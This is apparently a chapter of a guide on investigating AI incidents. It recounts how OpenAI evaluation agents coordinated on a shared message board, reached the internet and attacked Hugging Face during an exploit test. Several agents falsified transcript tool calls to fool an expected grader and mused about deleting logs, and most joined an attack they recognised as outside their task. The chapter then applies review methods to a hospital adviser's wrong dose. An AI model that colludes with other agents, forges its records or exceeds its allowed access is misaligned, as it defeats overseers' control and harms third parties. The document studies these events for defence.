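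No person read these agents' answers and decided what to do with them, so the investigators never faced the question that stopped Penda's review of the infant's death, which was whether the clinician had seen the alerts. But they did have to work out what language models had done, and why, from records that were incomplete, partly false and mostly held by the company that had run the models. Anyone investigating an AI adviser that runs on a provider's servers could face the same problems.

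### The attack in July 2026

The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software and asks it to exploit a particular weakness. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure how much the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone. But the agents found a shared server where they could leave messages for one another, as well as ways onto the internet.

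METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

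### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines so that the logs, which contained stolen credentials, stayed there.

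A hospital that plans to use a hosted model to sort its records should first test whether they trigger a filter, since thousands of entries about overdoses conceivably could.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a more detailed timeline that Hugging Face published later, covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613, sorted into about 6,280 clusters. The company was lucky to have much of this evidence. The agents had used an outside computer as a base, and Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion. They matched these with the company's own logs and found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with cybersecurity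 tests.

Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told the magazine that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud services was set to run only as a simulation. If the log had recorded only the name of each request, the requests would have looked like attempted sabotage.

Hugging Face could not establish who had attacked it. When it announced the intrusion, it did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody could download.

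### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had the opposite problem. It had plenty of records of its agents but had not connected them with an attack. Its technical report lists several occasions when staff or monitoring systems noticed something.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission |
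| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a server as a message board |
| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic had brought the server down, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure |

On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the outage in July, OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

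OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the message board and its significance were not apparent at the time to the leaders in charge of incident response. The staff who responded on 27 June had already found the board, but that information had not reached the leaders who needed it. A hospital could make the same mistake if a pharmacist reported an odd dose to the ward but nobody told the staff who maintain the document store.

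It is also unclear what happened to the older messages. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, says the company deleted them after the outage. The technical report says OpenAI preserved the server's storage. These accounts can both be true if the company made a copy before deleting the messages, which is the right order.

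OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating the 19 July alert, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own logs.

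Neither company could have been sure of this alone. It took them until 20 July, nine days after the break-in and 55 days after the first observation in May.

### Seven questions and six days

In July, METR proposed that companies track incidents in which AI agents act against their users' intentions, and that independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 such incidents involving agents from major developers.

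On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack:

- Which models took part, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the evaluation itself contribute?

OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. The table compares what METR had called for with what its team received.

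| METR's proposal | The team's access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysis; OpenAI had locked away the main model, even from its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with the original chains of thought; most had small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |

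The team also received about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, and the rest included about 63,000 separate messages. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it valued that use at roughly $400,000.

Without the main model, the team could not replay the incident or test whether the agents would still attack without a particular message or instruction. The clinic's investigator ran this kind of test with version 3 of the guideline. OpenAI ran a broadly similar experiment. In its preliminary tests, models were up to 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they had the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers. This result may well be right, but METR's agreement did not cover checking it. The NTSB was in a similar position with Uber's claim about its revised braking software.

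### Tracing 100 messages

An investigator needs to know how much of the activity a set of records covers before drawing conclusions from it. On its first two visits, METR's team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The message board was a separate record of the same events, so the team used it to test this selection. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one.

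Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI used a simpler selection rule this time, including every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. The team sampled another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to an agent in the set, but could not trace the remaining one.

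METR concluded that agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because 99 successes in 100 give a Wilson interval of about 94.6% to 99.8% for the true share. Parts of many transcripts were also missing, so METR estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the activity. The test can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. METR found some communication outside the board and judged it to be a small part of the total.

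The larger set changed the findings. On the third visit, the team learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, was usually the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. The team had previously thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also learned that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

A hospital that collected its evidence by searching for "AC-DOSE version 3" would miss any copy of the old guideline with the wrong label, the same risk OpenAI took in its first selection. The hospital could easily adapt METR's test by drawing 100 orders with an advice identifier from the prescribing system and looking for the complete advice record behind each one.

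### Missing times and missing segments

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the team estimated them. Agents sometimes came across the real time, for example in a reply from a website. The team used these times as fixed points and spaced the actions between them evenly.

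The team tested the method about 139,000 times, each time hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. METR acknowledges that the test provides little evidence about accuracy in stretches with few known times. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates among them were correct to within a few minutes.

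Timestamp errors of a few minutes can hide which of two agents acted first, even if they matter little in an account of a five-day event. METR found at least three agents that seemed to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method later spread to others. It could not tell whether the other agents had ignored these earlier successes or its own timestamps were wrong. The hospital's record of 12 March avoids this problem by including a time for each step, which adds only a few bytes.

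Resets of the computers running the agents erased an estimated 3% to 4% of the activity that took place after agents had found the message board. A reset also returned the agent to an earlier state. In one transcript, the agent mentions in its reasoning messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts appear to stop early. A large share of the agents ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and METR does not know why.

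### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, contain tool calls that agents falsified. In one, the recorded command should have returned "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run in its place.

According to their reasoning text, the agents expected an automated grader to read the transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to make the record show an approved method. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

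All the falsified calls that METR found were small, obvious trials. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out because a successful forgery might leave no sign in the transcript. Its automated search had also missed several cases that the team knew about from other evidence.

OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. METR, however, says agents altered results in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one METR had. Anyone relying on OpenAI's assurance would need to know which log it covers.

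A hash chain would have protected "SPOOFTEST", so the case is a practical reason to use a separate recorder that the agent cannot reach. In October 2026, METR argued that organisations should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security.

A chain of thought can leave out the real reasons for an answer, but these agents wrote quite openly about tampering in theirs, apparently without expecting a grader to read them. One that was considering whether to delete a local log wrote, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." An investigator who saw only the recorded actions would have had much less reason to suspect the agents.

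### The AI analyst

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but did not have time to read much of the output from some searches, including the final one for attempts to evade security monitoring.

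The model made errors that took the team some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it once reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model's summaries also tended to take the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, the model replied that the first review might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

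GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no instance of the model deliberately misleading the team, but says it might have missed one. The team believed that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the job would have been impossible in six days without AI.

Hugging Face avoided this conflict of interest partly by luck. It chose GLM-5.2 because the commercial models had refused the work, and it did not know at the time which model had attacked it. An organisation that investigates its own adviser can deliberately choose a model from a different developer. It will also need much less help from AI. A pharmacist can read the 3,912 tokens in the context window of 12 March in about 15 minutes, so the hospital would need AI only to search its other records for similar cases.

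### Disagreement about the motive

The investigators agree about most of what the agents did but not about why they did it. Hugging Face concluded that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, however, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they did not know how to make an answer look legitimate. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help.

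METR's explanation is the best supported because it draws on the messages and the reasoning text, whereas Hugging Face had only the agents' actions. METR's explanation still depends partly on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts also show that the agents had instructions to use only the intended weakness, and that many recognised the attack as outside their task but joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. METR searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

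OpenAI added evidence that METR could not have gathered alone. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks drove agents to look for other ways to pass, although the comparison cannot show what they would have done with solvable ones.

| Investigator | Main evidence | What it could not establish alone |
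|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs, and agents' logs from an outside computer | Which model had attacked it, and who was running the model |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, server logs, alerts and training records | That its agents were Hugging Face's intruder, until the credentials matched |
| METR and Redwood | Transcripts, the message board and interviews | How the behaviour had arisen in training, or what would have prevented it |

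After a harmful recommendation, the evidence would probably be divided in much the same way between the hospital, the provider and any outside expert.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI chose the dates that the outside team, METR, could examine, supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, while the private version had over a hundred. METR states that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

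Critics replied that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. OpenAI can decline to invite METR next time, so METR has a reason to be lenient. The critics also thought the team was far too small, and they objected that the dates it covered excluded both the agents' first message boards in May and the later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some wanted investigators with the kind of access that the NTSB has. One argued that METR should have withdrawn if it could not examine how the agents first began to coordinate.

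METR acknowledges that it was aware a report like its own could discourage companies from giving outsiders access, and that this influenced its decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. It also credits OpenAI with inviting it back twice and providing more data when the first set proved inadequate, and it considers the exercise an excellent precedent.

The critics' objection is strong for anything that depends on OpenAI's word, such as its assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts. It is weaker against the tracing test, which OpenAI could not have passed with a selective set of transcripts unless it had also removed the matching messages from the board. The finding about falsified transcripts also remained after OpenAI's review, although it is hard to square with the company's own report.

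METR's terms were better than those of the Cruise inquiry, where the company under investigation hired and paid the law firm. They were much weaker than those in aviation, where an airline can advise the investigators but cannot edit their report. METR could test whether its evidence was complete, but only within limits that OpenAI had set and METR could not change.

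## How to conduct a review, from first alert to findings

A hospital reviewing its own adviser would be free of the limits that OpenAI set for METR, but it would have no standard procedure to follow. In June 2026, AI Investigations wrote that nobody had established a method for investigating AI incidents. It had compiled files on three cases, including one in which an agent deleted a company's live database, and had found no formal investigation of any. The hospital would therefore have to borrow a procedure from safety work in other fields and adapt it to language models.

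### What should start a review

Harm should trigger a review, for example if the patient in the anticoagulant case bled on 19 March after seven daily doses of 20 mg. A near miss, such as a pharmacist's correction, should trigger one too. Couto and Welch (2026), in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*, note that England's framework counts near misses as incidents. A review could also start when a clinician rejects a recommendation as out of date, or when a routine check finds a superseded guideline in the document store before anyone has relied on it.

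Complaints are easier to miss, because patients often don't know that an AI adviser was involved in their care. Staff who handle complaints should check whether the order in question has an advice identifier.

The hospital can't investigate every trigger in depth. NHS England's *Patient safety learning response toolkit* reserves full investigations for incidents and near misses that indicate significant risks and could teach the organisation something new. The bleed meets both criteria. Other patients may be on the wrong dose, and other hospitals using the same product may have the same fault.

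### The first day

The hospital should first place an incident hold, copy the document store and its index, and then block version 3. It should also copy the search settings, software versions and page layout, and export the advice record. Someone should check the record's hash against the one stored outside the hospital and start the chain of custody. When the hospital notifies the provider of the hold, it should also ask which model version produced the answer.

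Meanwhile, a second person should search for every patient whose advice drew on version 3, so that clinicians can check those patients' doses without waiting for the findings.

Stopping an agent that is still acting can destroy evidence. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only if those steps fail. An adviser that has already answered is easier to deal with, but the conversation may still be open. Reviewers should not type "Why did you recommend 20 mg?" into it, because the question would change the conversation and might push older text out of the context window.

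The team should also write down what it could not obtain and why. If the provider has already deleted its copy, the team should report that as a finding.

### Who should lead

The review leader should not come from the ward, the anticoagulation committee or the team that runs the adviser, since the leader may have to criticise any of them. The leader also needs written authority to demand records from all three.

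The people who know the system best may steer the review away from their own work. In slides from 2019, EFCOG, a group of American energy contractors, recommends bringing such experts in for sessions of about two hours instead of making them team members. The hospital could treat the people who maintain the adviser as witnesses and form its core team from a patient-safety investigator, a pharmacist from another department, an engineer who can read the logs and somebody trained in human factors.

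Different people should handle learning, discipline and litigation, and they should keep separate files. All three processes can use the original advice record, but notes from the learning interviews should stay within the review as far as the law allows. Managers also need written criteria, in line with just culture, for referring someone to a disciplinary process, so that they don't decide according to how badly the patient was hurt.

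Legal pressure can affect the review even before it begins. HSSIB found that coroners' expectations can influence which kind of review an organisation chooses.

### One timeline from several clocks

The adviser's recorder, the laboratory and the prescribing system each have their own clock. Before merging their logs, the investigator looks for an event that two of them recorded. Here, the recorder logged the laboratory query at 14:02:08 and the laboratory server logged the same query at 14:06:08, so the laboratory's clock was four minutes ahead of the recorder's.

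| Event on 12 March | Time in the source | Source | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician asks for a dose | 14:02:07 | Recorder | 14:02:07 |
| Adviser requests the kidney result | 14:06:08 | Laboratory server | 14:02:08 |
| Answer appears on the screen | 14:02:12 | Display log | 14:02:12 |
| Clinician orders 20 mg | 14:03:05 | Prescribing system | 14:03:05 |
| Nurse gives the first dose | 18:00 | Nurse's entry | About 18:00 |

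Without the correction, the request for the kidney result would appear to come three minutes after the order. An investigator might then conclude that the adviser had recommended a dose without knowing the patient's kidney function.

Logs from different organisations also show different things. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a deployer's logs may be more useful for showing how a tool affected an agent, while the tool provider's logs may reveal more about what the tool did. The hospital therefore needs the laboratory's log as well as the adviser's.

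People's accounts will differ too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that there may be no single truth about an incident between people and AI agents. The timeline should keep conflicting accounts side by side until the evidence settles the differences.

### Three kinds of cause

A team that has found version 3 in the record will be tempted to stop looking. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into three groups, which the team can use to generate other explanations to test.

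- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's input, processes its output and connects it to tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task or setting. The task may be unclear, a tool may fail, or the information may be missing, malicious or outdated.
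- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. Ezell and colleagues use the term for an agent's behaviour and do not claim that a model thinks like a person.

This approach is adapted from human-factors methods, which trace an accident back from an individual's mistake to the conditions behind it. One of these methods, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System used in aviation, has levels for unsafe acts, their preconditions, supervision and the organisation.

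The framework also lists the information investigators need. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and each piece of scaffolding. System documentation and access cover change logs, settings and the means to run the same version again. Tool information covers what each tool could do, its version and state at the time, and any errors.

Ezell and colleagues include a table that matches each item with the factors it helps to identify. They list tool information under contextual factors, change logs under system factors, and reasoning text under all three. They list the user's prompt and outside information only under contextual factors. This seems too narrow, because an investigator needs to see a passage to show that a model overlooked it.

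On 12 March, the outdated guideline was a contextual factor. The limit of two passages and the search's failure to exclude superseded documents were system factors. The model made no cognitive error, because it correctly applied the text it received. The outpatient clinic's adviser made a cognitive error when it recommended the old dose despite receiving both versions of the guideline.

Ezell and colleagues designed the framework for agents, which act on their own. It has no category for a clinician who accepts advice, or for a hospital that fails to withdraw old guidelines. It also can't make up for missing records. Ezell's team tried it on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious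 and followed them anyway.

Pustozerova and colleagues add items for attacks on agents, including every read from and write to an agent's memory. If the hospital's adviser remembers earlier conversations, investigators need those entries too.

### Testing the rival explanations

Before running any replays, the team should write down, for each explanation, what the records would contain if that explanation were wrong, and then look for it. This order matters because almost any replay result can seem to fit an explanation afterwards.

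Suppose that, as expected, nearly all replays of 12 March with the recorded context window recommended 20 mg, and nearly all recommended 15 mg when the investigator replaced the version 3 passage with the version 4 passage. The other evidence in this table is also invented.

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser used a superseded guideline | Version 3 was in the context window and sets 20 mg for this patient; replacing it changed the replayed dose | None found |
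| The laboratory value was wrong | The dose depends on it, and a mislabelled sample would leave every log in agreement | Separate samples from the day before and the day after gave 43 and 40 ml/min, close to the recorded 42 |
| The model update of 11 February caused the error | The hospital's tests after the update did not cover two versions of one guideline | In the month before the update, the adviser gave the version 3 dose in all nine similar cases where it had retrieved only version 3 |
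| The clinician misread the advice | The answer was in view for only 19 seconds | The screen displayed 20 mg and the clinician ordered 20 mg |
| The clinician already intended to order 20 mg | Version 3 was in force until January; nobody recorded a first judgment | The clinician asked an open question and told the reviewers that they had not decided on a dose |

The laboratory explanation needs the most care. Creatinine clearance is often calculated from the patient's weight, so one wrong weight could distort all three results. The team should check how the hospital weighed the patient. Even under version 4, 20 mg would have been the right dose if the true clearance was above 50.

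In this case the weight was correct, so the superseded guideline is the only remaining explanation for the adviser's answer. How the clinician came to order the dose is less certain.

A three-level scale is enough to grade these conclusions. "High" confidence means independent records agree and the explanation has passed a test it could have failed. "Moderate" means the evidence favours the explanation but a reasonable alternative remains. "Low" means the explanation fits the facts but nobody has been able to test it.

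On this scale, the hospital can have high confidence that version 3 led the adviser to recommend 20 mg. It can have moderate confidence that the advice led to the order, because the clinician gave their account after the harm and has an interest in the review's outcome. Haematologists should judge whether the extra 5 mg a day caused the bleed. They might say with moderate confidence that it contributed, since some patients bleed on the correct dose.

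### CAST and the search for a root cause

So far the review has explained the recommendation but not why version 3 was still in the document store two months after the hospital had replaced it. Many organisations would use root cause analysis to find out. Under the NHS definition quoted in *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* (2025), reviewers should look beyond individuals to underlying causes, but in practice they often stop at the first cause they can fix.

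*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025) found that investigations identified a median of only two contributing factors. Of all the factors, 47% concerned individuals, mostly the care team. In 11% of investigations, these were the only factors identified, and 23% identified none.

Nancy Leveson, who wrote the standard account of the Therac-25 accidents, developed an alternative called Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes safety as a problem of control. People and software keep a system safe by acting on a model of its state, which they update from feedback. An accident can happen when that model is wrong or feedback is missing, even if every component works as designed.

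A CAST review begins with the hazard and the rule that should have prevented it. Here the hazard is a dose based on a guideline that is no longer in force. The reviewers map everyone who had some control over that hazard, working outwards from those closest to the event. They ask what each was responsible for, what each did or failed to do, and why that made sense to them at the time. They then look for weaknesses that affect several of those involved and recommend changes to the system as a whole.

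Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* analyze a crash with a similar cause. In 2006, the crew of Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and it was too short. Their airport chart was out of date because of construction work. The airport had faxed a notice of the change to Comair, but the airline's process did not pass it on to the crew. Comair trusted the airport's recorded broadcast to include such notices, but the controllers had left some out. The chart's publisher believed its software always alerted staff to new data they needed to assess.

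Reviewers who looked only at the crew's actions would have blamed them for not checking the runway heading. The crew did fail to check it, but the next crew with the same chart might fail to check it too. The hospital's analysis might look like this example, in which the interview answers are invented.

| Who | Responsibility | What went wrong | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Choosing a safe dose | Ordered 20 mg without opening the source | The adviser was usually right, and the page did not show the version number |
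| Pharmacist | Uploading version 4 | Left version 3 searchable | On the hospital's intranet, a new upload replaces the old file |
| Anticoagulation committee | Keeping the guideline current | Approved version 4 without ordering the withdrawal of version 3 | Members thought that the pharmacist did this |
| Team that runs the adviser | Testing it | Never tested two versions of one guideline | Nobody told the team when guidelines changed |

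Each of them assumed that something else in the system dealt with the old version, and none received feedback that would have corrected the assumption. Reviewers looking for a single root cause would probably have settled on the pharmacist's upload, and the hospital would have retrained only the pharmacist.

### When a simpler method is enough

CAST takes time and training, which most wards lack. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, Wong (2021) identifies both as obstacles to using it in health care. Wong simplified the method and trained a hospital safety team to use it. The team learned more than with its usual technique and found unsafe decisions by management as well as by frontline staff. But the team analysed only one incident, and Leveson, who developed CAST, supervised the thesis.

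In *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) had staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission apply the method to two real events with an expert's help. Participants said that most of what they found was missing from the official investigations. Teams of about four or more people produced the most consistent results. However, about a third of the participants missed some sessions, and much of the evidence is participants' opinions of the method.

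There is no strong evidence that deeper analysis leads to safer care. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied whether investigations lead to improvements that reduce harm. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025) concludes that current incident reviews do not effectively reduce preventable harm.

The simpler methods are therefore a reasonable choice when time is short. Homerton's *What are the PSIRF learning responses* describes a "swarm huddle", in which the staff involved meet within a few hours of an incident. In an after action review, which takes longer, participants usually discuss what they expected to happen, what did happen, why the two differed and what they can learn. The effectiveness of after action reviews in health care is also unknown, according to a study summarised in *Proceedings of the 6th UK and Ireland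 implementation science research conference* (2024).

In the anticoagulant case, a huddle with the advice record on a screen could identify version 3 within an hour. That would be enough to protect other patients, and a full CAST review could follow over the next few weeks. If a pharmacist catches a one-off typing error, the huddle may be all the hospital needs.

### Findings and recommendations

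Weak recommendations can waste a good analysis. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (2023) found that fewer than 7% of the recommendations it examined were strong or aimed at the system. In one example from *Our first review* (2020), a study of Hong Kong hospitals, investigators blamed a wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin on unclear verbal communication between staff, but did not say what had been unclear. They recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

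"Remind clinicians to check the adviser's sources" would be just as weak, because the source would have confirmed the wrong dose. The hospital's review could instead reach these findings.

| Finding | Confidence | Recommendation | How to check the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser recommended 20 mg because its search returned version 3 and its software left out version 4 | High | Have the software check every retrieved guideline against a list of those in force, and withhold the dose if the guideline is not on it | Put a dummy superseded guideline in a test copy of the store and ask for a dose |
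| Version 3 stayed searchable because no person or program was responsible for withdrawing it | High that nobody withdrew it; moderate on why | Make the approval of a new version withdraw the old one automatically, and name one owner for the process | Search the live index for old versions after each of the next ten updates |
| The clinician probably relied on the advice, and the page hid the version number that could have raised doubts | Moderate | Show the version and date beside the dose, and ask for the clinician's own dose first when starting an anticoagulant | Watch clinicians use the new page, and compare their first doses with their orders |

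Before basing the second finding on the missing log entry, the team should withdraw a dummy document and check that the log records the withdrawal.

The report should keep observations separate from inferences and include any disagreements. The family, the clinician and the provider should receive it, and other hospitals that use the same adviser should get at least the findings. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports could contain redacted logs, with the complete logs available to investigators on request.

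The hospital should also ask a lawyer which authorities must receive a report, and by when. Pustozerova and colleagues read the EU's recent changes as postponing the requirements for high-risk systems but not the reporting duty in Article 73, which they say has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer that assumes the reporting duty was also postponed could miss a deadline.

Each recommendation needs a named owner and a date, and the review should stay open until somebody outside the owner's team has checked that the change was made. *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* (2014) cites research showing that investigators spend surprisingly little time on recommendations compared with the rest of their work. HSSIB also publishes a tool for judging the quality of review reports, which the hospital could use on its own report before releasing it.

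### AI tools in the analysis

An AI tool can help search thousands of records for similar cases and draft a timeline. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that the software company's AI assistant found the cause of a slow service in eight minutes, 20 minutes before the engineers on call. This is a vendor's account of one case involving its own product, and the assistant was looking for a technical fault, not the reasons for a person's decision.

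The tool should work on a copy of the evidence and have no power to change anything. *You stay in control*, the documentation for another commercial product, describes a similar arrangement in which the AI investigates and recommends, and people decide whether to act. The AI can propose a code change, but a person has to review and merge it.

METR's experience with its AI analyst is a good reason to check everything that matters. Every statement in the hospital's draft should point to a record, and a person should open that record before the statement goes into the report. To find out what the tool misses, the team can hide 20 known cases of version 3 among the records and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 17, the team should assume that the list of affected patients is also incomplete. An ordinary database search for the guideline's hash would be a more reliable way to list those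 patients.

### Readiness tests

A hospital can test its readiness before anyone gets hurt. Someone outside the adviser's team picks a past order at random from the prescribing system, gives the reviewers only the order number, and times how long they take to reconstruct what the clinician asked, what the model received, what appeared on the screen and what the clinician did.

The order must come from the prescribing system because a sample from the adviser's own log could never reveal a missing record. Some exercises should use orders from the previous week and others orders near the end of the retention period, when keys, guidelines and retired models are most likely to cause problems.

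The hospital can compare results over time with a few measures:

- the time until the reviewers have the context window, and the time until they have everything they can get
- the share of fields recovered, with the missing ones named
- the share of recovered fields that match a hash lodged outside the hospital
- the number of people and companies the reviewers had to ask
- whether they could still replay the advice on the same model version
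- whether a second team, working separately, reached the same account

The hospital's record of 12 March has 23 fields. A team that recovered 22 of them would score 96%, but if the missing field was the guideline's version, the review would probably fail. The hospital should mark a few fields as essential and count an exercise as failed if any of them is missing.

One successful exercise is also weak evidence that the records are complete. Even if the hospital recovered all the essential fields in 12 monthly exercises in a row, up to about 22% of its records could still be incomplete, at 95% confidence. An automatic check of 100 random orders, with no failures, would lower that limit to about 3%. But the automatic check can only confirm that the fields exist, while the timed exercise also tests whether people can find the records, read them and get an answer from the provider.

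The hospital should judge an exercise mainly by the faults it uncovers, such as an expired key or a provider's contact who has left the company, and repeat it after fixing them. Better scores would not prove that real investigations had improved. To show that, the hospital would have to compare its reviews from before and after it introduced the exercises, and organisations seldom leave the records for such a comparison. *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews* (Brennan and Abimbola, 2024) found only three health-emergency reviews with a comparable follow-up.
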